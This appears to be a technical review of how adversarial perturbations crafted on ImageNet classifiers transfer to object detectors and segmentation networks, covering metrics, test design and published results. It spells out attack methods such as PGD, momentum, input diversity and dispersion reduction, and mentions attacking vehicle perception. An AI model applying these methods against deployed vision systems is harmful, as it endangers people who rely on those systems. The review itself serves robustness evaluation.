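# Transfer of classifier-crafted adversarial perturbations to object detectors and segmentation networks

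## Classifiers, detectors, segmentation networks and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a neural network misread it and usually too faint for a person to notice. Most of what researchers know about such perturbations comes from image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole image. Work on object detectors, which put labelled boxes around things, lags well behind, as Winter, Martini and colleagues point out in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (2026). Yet cars and robots depend largely on detectors and on semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel. Someone without access to the network inside a vehicle can still download a classifier in minutes. If perturbations computed on that classifier also cause errors in the vehicle's network, that person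 could use them to test the network or to attack it.

### One street, three outputs

The Stanford textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a car at a busy intersection. Suppose the car's camera takes one picture showing two cars, a few pedestrians and a stretch of road.

A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, outputs a score for each of a thousand labels, and its answer is the label with the highest score. For this picture, the answer might be "traffic light", which does not give the position or number of traffic lights. ImageNet also has no general label for pedestrians.

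A detector outputs a list of the objects it finds in an image. Each entry contains a class, a confidence between 0 and 1, and four numbers that give the position, width and height of a box around the object. For example, an entry might label a tall, narrow box "pedestrian" with a confidence of 0.91. The length of the list varies with the number of objects detected.

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel in an image. An image of 1,280 by 720 pixels gets 921,600 labels, each a class such as "road", "building" or "pedestrian". Two pedestrians who overlap in the image merge into a single region. A related task, instance segmentation, separates them by giving each object its own mask.

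### Scoring boxes and pixels

Both standard scores use intersection over union (IoU), the area two shapes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical shapes have an IoU of 1, and shapes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

Detectors are scored by mean average precision (mAP). Suppose a street scene contains two cars and the detector returns three "car" boxes. The first, with confidence 0.9, overlaps one car with an IoU of 0.8. The second, with confidence 0.7, is on a hedge. The third, with confidence 0.6, overlaps the other car with an IoU of 0.6. If a box counts as correct when its IoU is at least 0.5, one goes through the boxes in order of confidence and records the precision (the share of boxes so far that are correct) each time a new car is found. The precision is 1/1 at the first car and 2/3 at the second, so the average precision for cars is about 0.83. If a perturbation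 suppresses the third box, the detector misses the second car and the average precision falls to 0.50. The mAP is the mean over classes, so average precisions of 0.83 for cars and 0.50 for pedestrians give an mAP of 0.67.

Attack papers use two conventions for mean average precision (mAP). On the older PASCAL VOC dataset, it is the average over classes at a single IoU threshold of 0.5. On COCO, the dataset now in general use, it is also averaged over ten thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, reserve the term mAP for an average over thresholds. The stricter thresholds penalize loose boxes. At 0.75, the third box in the example no longer counts, and the average precision for cars drops to 0.50 even without an attack.

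Segmentation networks are scored by mean IoU, or mIoU, which averages the IoU of each class. If an image has six road pixels and four pedestrian pixels, and the network labels one pedestrian pixel as road, then road has an IoU of 6/7 and pedestrian 3/4, so the mIoU is about 0.80. Every class counts equally, however few pixels it has. On an image with 96 road pixels and 4 pedestrian pixels, a network that outputs "road" everywhere gets 96% of the pixels right but has an mIoU of only 0.48.

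### Backbone and head

The three kinds of network have similar structures. Each begins with a backbone, a deep stack of layers that turns the image into a coarse grid of features, which are numbers that respond to edges, textures and larger shapes. With a ResNet-50, a common backbone, an image of 640 by 480 pixels becomes a grid of 20 by 15 cells with 2,048 numbers in each. The head then turns these features into the output. A classifier's head pools the whole grid and computes one score per label. The fully convolutional network, an early design for segmentation, scores every cell for every class and enlarges the resulting maps to the size of the image, adding finer features from earlier layers to recover sharp boundaries. A detector's head computes boxes and classes.

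Since the backbones are interchangeable, engineers seldom train one from scratch. They take a classifier already trained on ImageNet, replace its head and continue training on boxes or masks. Ren, He and colleagues (2015) already called this standard practice in *Faster R-CNN*. Transformer backbones start the same way, some from a larger version of ImageNet, according to *Rethinking Training from Scratch for Object Detection* (2021). Huang, Kane and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Real-Time Detection Transformer with Efficient Encoder Design*, still describe pretraining on ImageNet alone as the widely adopted route, although the fast detection transformers they compare against use backbones pretrained first on four million unlabelled images and then on ImageNet.

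Engineers start detectors from ImageNet weights mostly to save training time. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) trained the same detector on COCO with and without ImageNet weights. After 180,000 training steps, the pretrained version scored 40.3 mAP and the other 36.8. After 540,000 steps, they were nearly equal, at 41.1 and 41.3. Pretraining provides edge and texture features that the network would otherwise have to learn during detector training, but longer training can make up for its absence. A given detector therefore probably started from an ImageNet classifier, but this isn't certain.

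Detectors also differ in how much of the original classifier they keep. For Faster R-CNN with a VGG-16 backbone, Ren and colleagues froze the first two convolutional blocks at their ImageNet classifier weights and tuned the layers from the third block onward. *Proper Reuse of Image Classification Features Improves Object Detection* (2022) recommends freezing the whole backbone, because its weights can drift further from their starting values the longer it is fine-tuned.

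### How detectors find objects

A two-stage detector first proposes regions and then classifies them. In Faster R-CNN, the usual example, a small network slides over the backbone's feature grid and at each position considers nine reference boxes, called anchors, in three sizes and three shapes. A 1,000 by 600 pixel image has about 20,000 anchors. The network gives each one a score for containing an object of any class and a correction to its outline. Many of the resulting proposals cover the same object, so non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold (0.7 here), and repeats with the highest-scoring box left. About 2,000 proposals remain, and Ren and colleagues passed as few as 300 of them to the second stage at test time. For each proposal, the second stage cuts out the matching features, pools them to a fixed size,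 and outputs a class and a refined box.

One-stage detectors skip the proposal step. The first YOLO ("You Only Look Once") divided the image into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, and each cell output two boxes with confidences and one set of class probabilities, for 98 boxes in all. It processed 45 images a second, compared with about 7 for the two-stage detectors of the time, but it did poorly on small objects that shared a cell. SSD and RetinaNet, also one-stage detectors, predict from anchors in a single pass. Most one-stage detectors also need non-maximum suppression at the end, though some recent YOLO versions do not.

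Detection transformers began with DETR, which Carion, Massa and colleagues introduced in *End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (2020). An ordinary ResNet, again with ImageNet weights, produces a feature grid, which attention layers process further by letting every cell draw on every other. DETR then uses a fixed set of object queries, learned vectors that each act as a slot for one possible object. Each query gathers information from the whole image and from the other queries, and yields either a box with a class or the answer "no object". In training, an algorithm matches each true object to exactly one query and the loss penalizes duplicates, so DETR needs neither anchors nor non-maximum suppression. Winter and colleagues class DETR as a one-stage detector, which is fair because it makes no region proposals, but it predicts boxes differently enough to deserve its own category.

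### Computing a perturbation

Training adjusts a network's weights to make a loss small, the loss being a number that measures how wrong the output is. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the image to make the loss large. Write *x* for the image, *y* for the correct answer, δ for the perturbation and *L* for the loss. The attacker looks for

maximum over δ of *L*(*x* + δ, *y*), where no entry of δ exceeds ε in size.

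The bound ε, called the perturbation budget, limits the change to each colour value of each pixel separately, so an attacker may alter every pixel as long as no colour value changes by more than ε. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so budgets are written as fractions of 255, such as 8/255 (about 3% of the range) or 16/255.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to search for such a δ. (The "descent" is on the negative of the loss; the loss itself goes up.) In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), each step computes

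*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)) ).

The gradient ∇*L* shows, for each colour value, whether raising it would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then returns any value that has left the budget to within it.

If a pixel's red value is 120 and the budget is 8/255, the value may range from 112 to 128. With a step of 2/255 and a gradient that stays positive, the first four steps raise it to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would give 130, which is 10 away from the original, so the projection returns it to 128. If changes to other pixels have by then made the gradient at this pixel negative, the sixth step lowers the value to 126. Implementations also keep every value between 0 and 255, so a value that starts at 3 can go down by only 3.

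Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from as many as 100,000 random starting points around a single image, on the small datasets MNIST and CIFAR10. The loss levelled off after a few steps and reached nearly the same final value each time, which is good evidence that PGD seldom misses a much better perturbation that gradients could find. This evidence applies only to the network under attack, and the perturbation with the highest loss on one network does not necessarily do the most damage to another.

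The update is not specific to classifiers. To attack a detector, an attacker uses the detector's loss instead. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) does this by adding the losses for wrong classes and misplaced boxes. The tasks differ in how many targets the network must get wrong for the attack to succeed. According to *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017), a classifier has one target (the whole image), a segmentation network has one per pixel, and the number of possible boxes for a detector grows with the square of the number of pixels.

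In the same paper, Xie and colleagues tested whether any perturbation of this size would have the same effect. On 736 test images, a segmentation network with a VGG backbone had a clean mIoU of 65.5%. Perturbations computed on that network lowered it to 4.1%. When the perturbations were randomly permuted, which left their strength unchanged, the mIoU was again 65.5%. The method sets no fixed limit on perturbation size, but in the paper's printed example every colour value changes by less than 10 out of 255.

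### From one network to another

The surrogate is the network used to compute a perturbation, and the victim is the network that receives the perturbed image. In a white-box attack they are the same network, and the attacker uses the victim's weights to compute the gradients, as in the 4.1% result. A black-box attack does not use the victim's weights. The attacker may be able to send the victim images and observe its outputs (each image sent is a model query), or may have only the surrogate. A perturbation computed on the surrogate transfers if it also harms a different victim.

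When the surrogate is a ResNet-50 classifier and the victim is a Faster R-CNN detector, PGD raises the classifier's loss on one label for the whole image. A classifier doesn't predict boxes or masks, so it is not obvious why its perturbations should harm networks that do.

If a perturbation crafted on a classifier transfers to a detector, the most likely reason is that their backbones are similar. To change the label, the perturbation has to change the features that reach the classifier's head. If the detector's backbone started from the same ImageNet weights and training has not changed them much, its features may well change in a similar way. The detector's head would then compute boxes from bad input, however well it was trained. Xie and colleagues found some transfer between detectors and segmentation networks, and Chen and colleagues found it between detectors and instance segmenters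 with the same backbone.

There are also reasons to expect little transfer. An attack may change a classifier's single label for an image by disrupting only the features of the most prominent object, which leaves a detector free to find the others. The survey *Object Detection in 20 Years* (2019) lists further mismatches between ImageNet classification and detection, including loss functions and typical object size. Classifiers also commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, while He and colleagues give 800 by 1,333 for COCO detectors, about twenty times as many pixels, so a pattern computed at the smaller size must still work after being enlarged. In the two studies that found transfer between tasks, the surrogate itself produced boxes or masks. A classifier's loss has no term that rewards a missing box or a misplaced boundary, so any damage to the victim network has to come through features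 that both networks happen to compute.

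## Designing a transfer test and scoring it

A transfer test compares the victim model's score on perturbed images with its score on clean ones. The test's design can change the result a great deal. The same attack on the same type of detector caused a 17% loss in one paper and a 54% loss in another. A tester has to choose the victim models and images first, then the perturbation budget, the number of attack steps, the controls and the scoring metric.

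### Victims and images

Testing older detectors lets readers compare a new result with published ones. Winter and colleagues report that YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN appear in more attack papers than any other detectors of their kind. Their own benchmark also includes FCOS (a one-stage detector without anchors), YOLOX (a later YOLO), Mask R-CNN with a transformer backbone, and the detection transformers DETR and DINO. A test without the newer networks can overstate the danger, since DINO lost far less of its score than the older detectors did.

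Identifying a victim detector requires its implementation and weights as well as its name. Winter and colleagues tested perturbations from TOG, an early attack on detectors. The perturbations lowered mAP from 78.72 to 1.88 on the YOLOv3 in TOG's own code, but only from 75.84 to 59.47 on the YOLOv3 in MMDetection, a widely used software library. The two models had the same architecture but different implementations and weights.

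The test images need ground-truth boxes or masks, which the usual test set for transfer between classifiers lacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes that set as 1,000 ImageNet-style images with one correct label each. Detector tests mostly use COCO or PASCAL VOC. Winter and colleagues tested COCO-trained detectors on the VOC 2007 test images, which works because COCO includes all the VOC classes.

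Testing a detector on images that differ from its training data may make it look more fragile than it is. When Winter and colleagues trained YOLOv3 further on clean VOC images, its score under one attack rose from 22.0 to 48.7 mAP, while its clean score stayed at 75.8. They credit the closer match between training and test images, but further training also changes the weights, which alone could weaken a perturbation.

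Victim models should not have been trained on the test images, because that inflates their clean scores. Xie and colleagues removed such images from their cross-task transfer test, which left 687 images for four networks and only 110 for a fifth. Computing time also limits how many images a test can use. The slower attacks in the benchmark took 44 to 84 seconds per image. At 44 seconds each, attacking the 4,952 VOC test images would take about 60 hours on one graphics card.

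### Budget and visibility

Wang and colleagues give a perturbation budget of 16/255 as common practice for transfer between classifiers. White-box tests of segmentation networks usually use 8/255, according to Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024) in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*. The larger budget makes weak transfer easier to detect, and the smaller one better indicates what a nearly invisible change can do. Running both takes little extra thought and avoids a later dispute over the choice of budget. *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that one attack may transfer better than another only because it changes the image more.

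The tester should measure the change on the finished image, because ordinary image files store colour values as whole numbers and rounding can undo a very small perturbation. The symbol ε also means different things in different papers. In EBAD, an attack that relabels objects, ε limits the total change. In CAA, which uses context to relabel objects, ε limits each step. Winter and colleagues found that CAA with ε = 10 changed the most altered colour value in an image by 43.5 on average.

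They therefore measured visibility in two further ways. L2 is the square root of the summed squares of all the changes:

L2 = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²).

A VOC photograph of 500 by 375 pixels has 562,500 colour values, so changing each by 5 gives an L2 of 750 × 5 = 3,750. The same change on an image twice as wide and twice as high gives 7,500, so L2 figures are comparable only at equal image size. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes the original and the attacked image through a classifier, here AlexNet, and measures the distance between the resulting features. Winter and colleagues could hardly see perturbations with an average LPIPS below 0.2 and saw artefacts above 0.3, though they call this a purely empirical observation. LPIPS may overstate how visible perturbations made on classifiers are, because it relies on classifier features, which such perturbations disturb.

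OSFD, an attack that distorts a detector's internal features, has a largest change of 7, the smallest in the benchmark, yet its LPIPS is nearly double that of EBAD with a largest change of 10. Some of that LPIPS probably comes from resizing, because OSFD also resizes the images, and Winter and colleagues computed its L2 and LPIPS after resizing them back. On a 500 by 375 image, changes of at most 7 cannot give an L2 above 5,250, but the reported average for OSFD on YOLOv3 is 8,256, so much of that distance must come from the resizing. This weakens the OSFD result as evidence for Winter and colleagues' conclusion that the largest change is a poor guide to visibility.

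### Number of steps

Attacks that aim for any wrong label usually run for ten steps, while Wang and colleagues use 300 for attacks that aim for a chosen label. With their step size of 1.6/255, a pixel reaches the 16/255 limit in ten steps only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. *SoK* (2023), a review of pitfalls in black-box testing, calls the number of steps arbitrary and recommends running each attack until its success levels off. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) tested seven iterative attacks and found that the best number of steps differed among them.

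Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, tested whether more steps overfit a perturbation to its surrogate. They used classifier surrogates and detector victims, at 20, 100 and 500 steps, and did not find overfitting. Their PGD perturbations from a VGG-16 classifier left a Faster R-CNN at 9.7 mAP on COCO after 20 steps of size 1, and at 4.9 after 100 steps of size 4. The step size changed along with the count, so the extra steps may not account for the whole drop. A weakly tuned baseline can still leave the detector with about twice the mAP that a well-tuned one does at the same perturbation budget.

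A tester who picks the best step count by checking the victim's score is querying the victim, which an attacker without access to it could not do. Tuning the step count on a separate detector avoids this problem.

### Controls for noise

Any change to an image may lower a detector's score by a few points, so a test has to separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of any change of the same size. Xie and colleagues do this by shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation, which leaves its largest change and L2 norm unchanged. They average the control scores over three shuffles.

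*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) used random noise with the same budget as its attack, ε = 8/255. Such noise is easy to produce but can be a weak control. If it is uniform between −ε and ε, its root-mean-square size is about 0.58 ε, whereas an attack that pushes most values to the limit comes close to ε. Changing every colour value by exactly +ε or −ε, with the sign chosen at random, removes the attack's size advantage.

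The relative drop makes these results comparable across victims with different clean scores:

relative drop = (clean score − attacked score) / clean score.

For the Faster R-CNN in the first row below, the attack gives (69.14 − 5.92) / 69.14 = 91.4%, and the shuffled perturbation gives 0.7%.

| Source and victim | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP (relative drop) | Control mAP (relative drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
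| Xie and colleagues: Faster R-CNN, white-box | 69.14 | 5.92 (91.4%) | shuffled: 68.68 (0.7%) |
| Xie and colleagues: R-FCN, transfer | 76.40 | 63.93 (16.3%) | shuffled: 76.23 (0.2%) |
| Jayasundara and colleagues: DETR, white-box | 42.1 | 0.97 (97.7%) | noise: 39.9 (5.2%) |
| Jayasundara and colleagues: DINO, white-box | 56.8 | 1.44 (97.5%) | noise: 56.2 (1.1%) |

The R-FCN row matters most for transfer. R-FCN is another two-stage detector, and the perturbation is the sum of two computed on Faster R-CNN networks. The damage is modest, but the shuffled version does almost none, so the pattern itself must have transferred. A control is hardly necessary when a white-box attack removes 90% of the score, but it is necessary when a transferred attack removes 6%, because noise alone can remove almost that much (5.2% on DETR).

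### Separating missed objects from wrong labels

mAP falls whether the detector misses an object, misplaces its box or mislabels it. Winter and colleagues add two scores to distinguish these errors, both at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

AP_loc is the average precision after merging all classes into one. A bus that the detector labels "car" still counts as found, so the score reflects only whether boxes sit on objects. CSR, the classification success ratio, is

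CSR = (true objects found and correctly labelled) / (all true objects).

CSR is the share of true objects for which the most confident sufficiently overlapping box has the correct label. Suppose a detector finds and labels ten objects correctly. An attack that relabels five leaves AP_loc at 1 and lowers CSR to 0.5. An attack that hides five lowers both to 0.5. CSR therefore depends on localization failures, because missing objects stay in the denominator, although Winter and colleagues describe it as independent of them. A low CSR suggests mislabelling only when AP_loc remains relatively high. EBAD produced this pattern on YOLOv3, reducing CSR by 51.0% and AP_loc by 19.5%.

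Both scores are less sensitive to false boxes. False boxes lower AP_loc only if they have higher confidence than some true boxes, and they usually don't change CSR. Counting false boxes per image, at the confidence threshold the real system uses, measures them directly.

The published breakdown probably contains a copying error. Its rows for FCOS and Mask R-CNN are identical, although the two detectors have quite different mAP results. The Mask R-CNN row is more likely to be the wrong one, because its clean AP_loc (81.6) is lower than its clean mAP (86.9), while every other detector's AP_loc is higher than its mAP.

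### Why results from different papers seldom compare

Two papers report very different results for EBAD on DETR with a ResNet-50 backbone. Jayasundara and colleagues report that mAP falls from 42.1 on clean images to 34.9 under attack, a relative drop of 17%. Winter and colleagues report a relative drop of 54% from a clean mAP of 80.3. The first test uses a budget of about 10/255 and COCO images, and averages over ten IoU thresholds. The second uses a budget of 30/255, VOC images and a single IoU threshold of 0.5. The different datasets and thresholds are much of the reason the clean scores differ. Relative drop corrects for the clean score but not for differences in budget, dataset or threshold.

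Nguyen and colleagues add that some papers test on a whole dataset and others on a subset or on private images, and that some attack every class and others only a few. Success rates are even harder to compare because each paper uses its own definition of success. For EBAD, an attack succeeds if the chosen object gets the chosen wrong label in a box with an IoU above 0.3. For DPAttack, which hides objects, an attack succeeds only if every box in the image disappears. A 60% success rate under one definition cannot be converted into a rate under the other.

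The remedy is to rerun the older attacks under the new conditions. Wang and colleagues reran more than a hundred attacks on classifiers this way and found that some performed no better than the baselines they were meant to replace.

### How a test can mislead

If the first row of a results table is already an attack, the clean scores may be missing. The detector results of Lu and colleagues have this problem. PGD leaves YOLOv3 at 33.5 mAP and Faster R-CNN at 9.7, but without their clean scores a reader can't tell how much of the gap between the two detectors the attack caused.

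Attacks are hard to compare when their budgets or step counts differ. The main comparison by Jayasundara and colleagues lists both, with budgets from 0.031 to 0.078 and step counts from 10 to more than 3,000. Their own attack uses the smallest budget in the table, so the unequal budgets do not favor it. The older results are copied from another paper, and their ranking means little because an attack with 50 steps places above one with 10. When a table doesn't list these values, the reader has to look for phrases like "default settings" in the text. Lu and colleagues handled this well by running the baselines twice, once with their usual settings and once with the new attack's step size and step count.

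The classifiers that Lu and colleagues used as surrogates take images of 224 or 299 pixels a side, much smaller than the usual detector input. A tester can enlarge the perturbation and add it to the full-size photograph, which keeps the photograph sharp but makes the perturbation's fine patterns coarser. Computing the perturbation on the full-size photograph avoids enlargement, but the objects are then at a scale the classifier was not trained on. Shrinking the photograph makes the detector miss small objects even before any attack.

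Resizing can also erase a perturbation. If neighbouring values change by +8, −8, +8 and −8, halving the width by averaging pairs leaves changes of 0 and 0. Winter and colleagues saw this effect with AFOG, a white-box attack on DETR. DETR scored 13.23 mAP on attacked images at the attack's own image size, and 66.56 after they resized those images to their original dimensions. The clean score in the same benchmark was 80.3, so the relative drop shrank from 84% to 17%.

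Nguyen and colleagues treat transfer between resolutions as a separate category. A results table is suspect if it gives an image size for the surrogate but not for the victim, or reports an L2 greater than the budget permits. Scoring the clean image after the same resizing and saving is a useful extra control. Resizing can also affect segmentation tests. Halmosi and colleagues scaled images differently from earlier work, got different scores for the same networks, and matched the published scores only when they copied the earlier processing.

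Many ImageNet pictures have no annotated boxes, so for these Lu and colleagues treated the detector's output on the clean image as the ground truth and scored its output on the attacked image against it. The clean score is then 100 by construction. The detector loses nothing for missing a pedestrian in both images, and its score falls if the perturbation makes it find a pedestrian it had missed. The score measures how much the output changed, which can be useful, but it does not measure accuracy. Readers can recognize this method by a clean score of exactly 100 or by detector scores on a dataset without boxes.

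mAP can hide the loss of an entire class. If a detector scores 80 on each of the 20 VOC classes and a perturbation reduces "person" to 0 without affecting the others, the mAP falls to 76. That is a relative drop of 5%, although the detector no longer finds any people. A table with a column for each class, rather than a single number per network, would show this.

In segmentation, an average can also hide failures on small objects. The usual mIoU pools each class's pixels over all images before dividing intersection by union. If a network perfectly labels a 10,000-pixel pedestrian in one photograph and misses a 100-pixel pedestrian in another, the pooled IoU for pedestrians is 10,000 / 10,100, or 0.99. Averaging the IoUs of the two photographs gives 0.50.

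Halmosi and colleagues compared both averages on a network trained to resist attacks, using the strongest of ten white-box attacks for each image at 8/255. The pooled mIoU fell from 72.09 to 32.79, a relative drop of 55%. The image-by-image mIoU fell from 74.07 to 13.20, a relative drop of 82%. In the predicted masks, the attacks deleted small objects and left large ones partly intact, which may explain the difference. *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation* (2023) recommends such finer scores alongside the pooled one, partly because they also allow worst-case figures. Each image's average must exclude classes that are absent from that image, since their IoU would be zero divided by zero.

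### What a report of the test must state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) asks for every attack with its settings, above all the number of steps. For transfer to detectors and segmentation networks, the full list is longer:

- the exact weights, backbone, training data and input size of each surrogate and victim;
- the dataset, the number of images, any overlap with training data, and the source of the true boxes or masks;
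- how the perturbation got from the surrogate's image size to the victim's;
- the largest change, L2 and LPIPS, measured on the saved images;
- the steps and step size of every attack, including the baselines, and any model queries spent on tuning;
- the clean score, attacked score and relative drop for each victim, with the IoU thresholds;
- the scores with shuffled perturbations or noise, and with resizing alone;
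- the scores for each class and, for segmentation, both the pooled and the image-by-image mIoU.

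## Perturbations made on ImageNet classifiers: the attacks and the measured damage

Perturbations computed on an ImageNet classifier can severely reduce the accuracy of a detector that the attacker has never run. Lu and colleagues used VGG-16, a classifier from 2014, as the surrogate and reduced a Faster R-CNN to 2.5 mAP on COCO. Gurbaxani and Mishra (2018), in *Traits & Transferability of Adversarial Examples against Instance Segmentation & Object Detection*, saw no visible effect on the same type of detector. The results probably differ mostly because the two groups computed their perturbations differently. Some attacks move the classifier's output away from the correct label, while others disturb the features in a middle layer without using the output.

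### Attacking the classifier's answer

PGD on a classifier raises the loss on the correct label. It nearly always fools the surrogate, the network used to compute the perturbation, but often fails on other networks. When Wang and colleagues ran the plain iterative attack on a ResNet-50 with a budget of 16/255, it fooled that network on 99.6% of images, VGG-16 on 36.5%, and Inception-v3 on 17.7%. The usual explanation is overfitting, in which the perturbation exploits details of one network's loss that other networks don't share. Three modifications are designed to prevent this.

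Momentum adds up the gradients of successive steps:

*g*ₜ₊₁ = μ · *g*ₜ + ∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*) / ‖∇*L*(*x*ₜ, *y*)‖₁

*x*ₜ₊₁ = Π( *x*ₜ + α · sign(*g*ₜ₊₁) ).

Dividing by the gradient's L1 norm (the sum of its absolute values) puts all steps on the same scale. The decay factor μ is usually 1. In that case, if the scaled gradients at one pixel are 0.003, 0.002 and −0.001 in three successive steps, the running sums are 0.003, 0.005 and 0.004. The pixel value therefore rises at all three steps, whereas plain PGD would lower it at the third.

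Input diversity randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size before some of the gradient computations (about half of them in Lu and colleagues' tests), so the perturbation has to work at slightly different scales and positions. Translation invariance is meant to keep the perturbation effective when the image shifts slightly. Averaging the gradients of many shifted copies would be slow, so the attack blurs the gradient of the unshifted image, which gives approximately the same result.

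In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, momentum raised the attack success rate on Inception-v3 from 17.7% to 37.4%. Adding input diversity to momentum raised it to 57.1%, while adding translation invariance to momentum raised it only to 38.9%. Tests on detectors often use all three together, a combination called TI-DIM.

### Flattening a middle layer

Dispersion reduction, the attack of Lu and colleagues, does not use the classifier's answer or the correct label. It looks for an image *x*′ that solves

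minimize Std( *f*ₖ(*x*′) ), where no colour value of *x*′ differs from *x* by more than ε.

Here *f*ₖ(*x*′) is the feature map at layer *k* of the classifier, and Std is the standard deviation of all the numbers in it. The attack repeats four operations:

1. Run the current image through the classifier as far as layer *k*.
2. Compute the standard deviation of the feature map.
3. Compute the gradient of that standard deviation with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels so as to lower it.
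4. Project the image back into the budget, as PGD does.

Suppose four features have the values 0, 2, 4 and 10, and the last responds to the edge of a wheel. Their standard deviation is 4.3. If the attack moves them to 3, 3.5, 4 and 5.5, the mean is still 4 but the standard deviation is 1.1, and the wheel feature barely stands out from the others. Lu and colleagues compare this to lowering the contrast of a photograph until nobody can make out the objects.

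For VGG-16 they attack the third convolution of the third block, the seventh of sixteen weight layers. They chose it by attacking the layers from the second block onward in turn and scoring YOLOv3, Faster R-CNN and DeepLabv3 (a segmentation network) on VOC images. All three are also victims in the main experiment, so the choice used information that an attacker without access to them would lack. This may not have mattered much, because the standard deviation also fell furthest in the middle layers, which an attacker can measure on the surrogate alone. The budget limits the drop in early layers, and the standard deviation is already small in late ones.

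The middle layer is a less obvious choice for ResNet-152. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) compared a shallow, a middle and a deep layer on 1,000 ImageNet images in the first version of the work, *Enhancing Cross-task Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*. With VGG-16, attacking the middle layer did the most damage to both detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOv3. It left RetinaNet at 18.3 mAP, against 31.8 for the shallow layer and 34.0 for the deep one. With ResNet-152, attacking the deep layer did more damage than attacking the middle one, leaving RetinaNet at 20.5 rather than 29.5 and YOLOv3 at 38.5 rather than 41.6. Lu and colleagues still attacked the middle layer of ResNet-152 in the main experiment, so those results may understate the damage possible with that surrogate.

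### The covariance argument

Lu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why flattening should lower any activation a network relies on. Write *a* = (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ) for the features and ā for their mean, and suppose that a later activation is a weighted sum of them, *y* = *w*₁*a*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ. A small step of size α that lowers the standard deviation changes each feature by

Δ*a*ᵢ = −α · (*a*ᵢ − ā) / ( (*n* − 1) · Std(*a*) ).

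Features above the mean fall and features below it rise. Multiplying each change by its weight and adding them up gives

Δ*y* = −α · Cov(*w*, *a*) / Std(*a*),

where Cov is the covariance of the weights and the features. (The conference paper prints a different constant, which affects the size of the change and not its direction.) An activation is large when the features are high where its weights are high. The covariance is then positive, so *y* falls. Nothing in the derivation depends on what *y* stands for. It could be the score for "bus" in a classifier or the evidence for a box in a detector.

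A large activation does not always imply a positive covariance. With weights (1, 2) and features (2, 1), the activation is 4 but the covariance is negative, and flattening the features to (1.5, 1.5) raises the activation to 4.5. A ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the features after it are never negative, and a high mean alone can produce a large sum. A lower activation also may not change the predicted class, because the activations of competing classes may fall as well.

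The derivation also assumes a single linear step from the features to the output, but VGG-16 has nine weight layers after the attacked one. A more serious problem for transfer is that *a* stands for the surrogate's features, and nothing in the derivation implies that the victim's features should flatten too. For that, Lu and colleagues rely on a separate hypothesis, that networks trained for different tasks detect similar simple patterns in their early layers.

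The opposite attack also works. In *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*, Haleta, Likhomanov and Sokol (2021) raise the standard deviation of a middle layer to a target of twice its clean value. By the formula above, this should strengthen every activation that flattening weakens. Yet with the same budget of 16/255, they found that amplification did more damage than reduction in most of their set-ups, against victims including YOLOv3, Mask R-CNN and DeepLabv3. The advantage was marginal in some cases and considerable on DeepLabv3.

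Their explanation is that some feature maps in a layer rise when others fall, which makes it hard to pull them to a common value within the budget but easy to push them further apart. The later layers then receive features unlike any in their training. This account fits both attacks better than the covariance argument does, since very flat features are also unusual.

### Damage to five detectors and two segmentation networks

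In the main experiment, Lu and colleagues used VGG-16, Inception-v3 and ResNet-152 as surrogates, a perturbation budget of 16/255, and 1,000 validation images each from COCO and VOC. The detectors were YOLOv3, RetinaNet, SSD, Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN. The segmentation networks were DeepLabv3 and a fully convolutional network (FCN), both with a ResNet-101 backbone. The table gives the COCO results with VGG-16 as the surrogate, using mAP for the detectors and mIoU for the segmentation networks. Step sizes are in units of 1/255.

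| Attack (steps × step size) | YOLOv3 | RetinaNet | SSD | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | DeepLabv3 | FCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (20 × 1) | 33.5 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 37.8 | 26.7 |
| Dispersion reduction (20 × 1) | 21.2 | 5.9 | – | 2.9 | 3.3 | 20.8 | 14.2 |
| PGD (100 × 4) | 21.6 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 | 22.3 | 17.1 |
| TI-DIM (100 × 4) | 19.5 | 7.7 | 7.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 23.8 | 18.9 |
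| Dispersion reduction (100 × 4) | 19.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 17.2 | 12.9 |
| Highest score under any attack | 47.5 | 24.6 | 25.2 | 27.0 | 27.5 | 52.7 | 38.5 |

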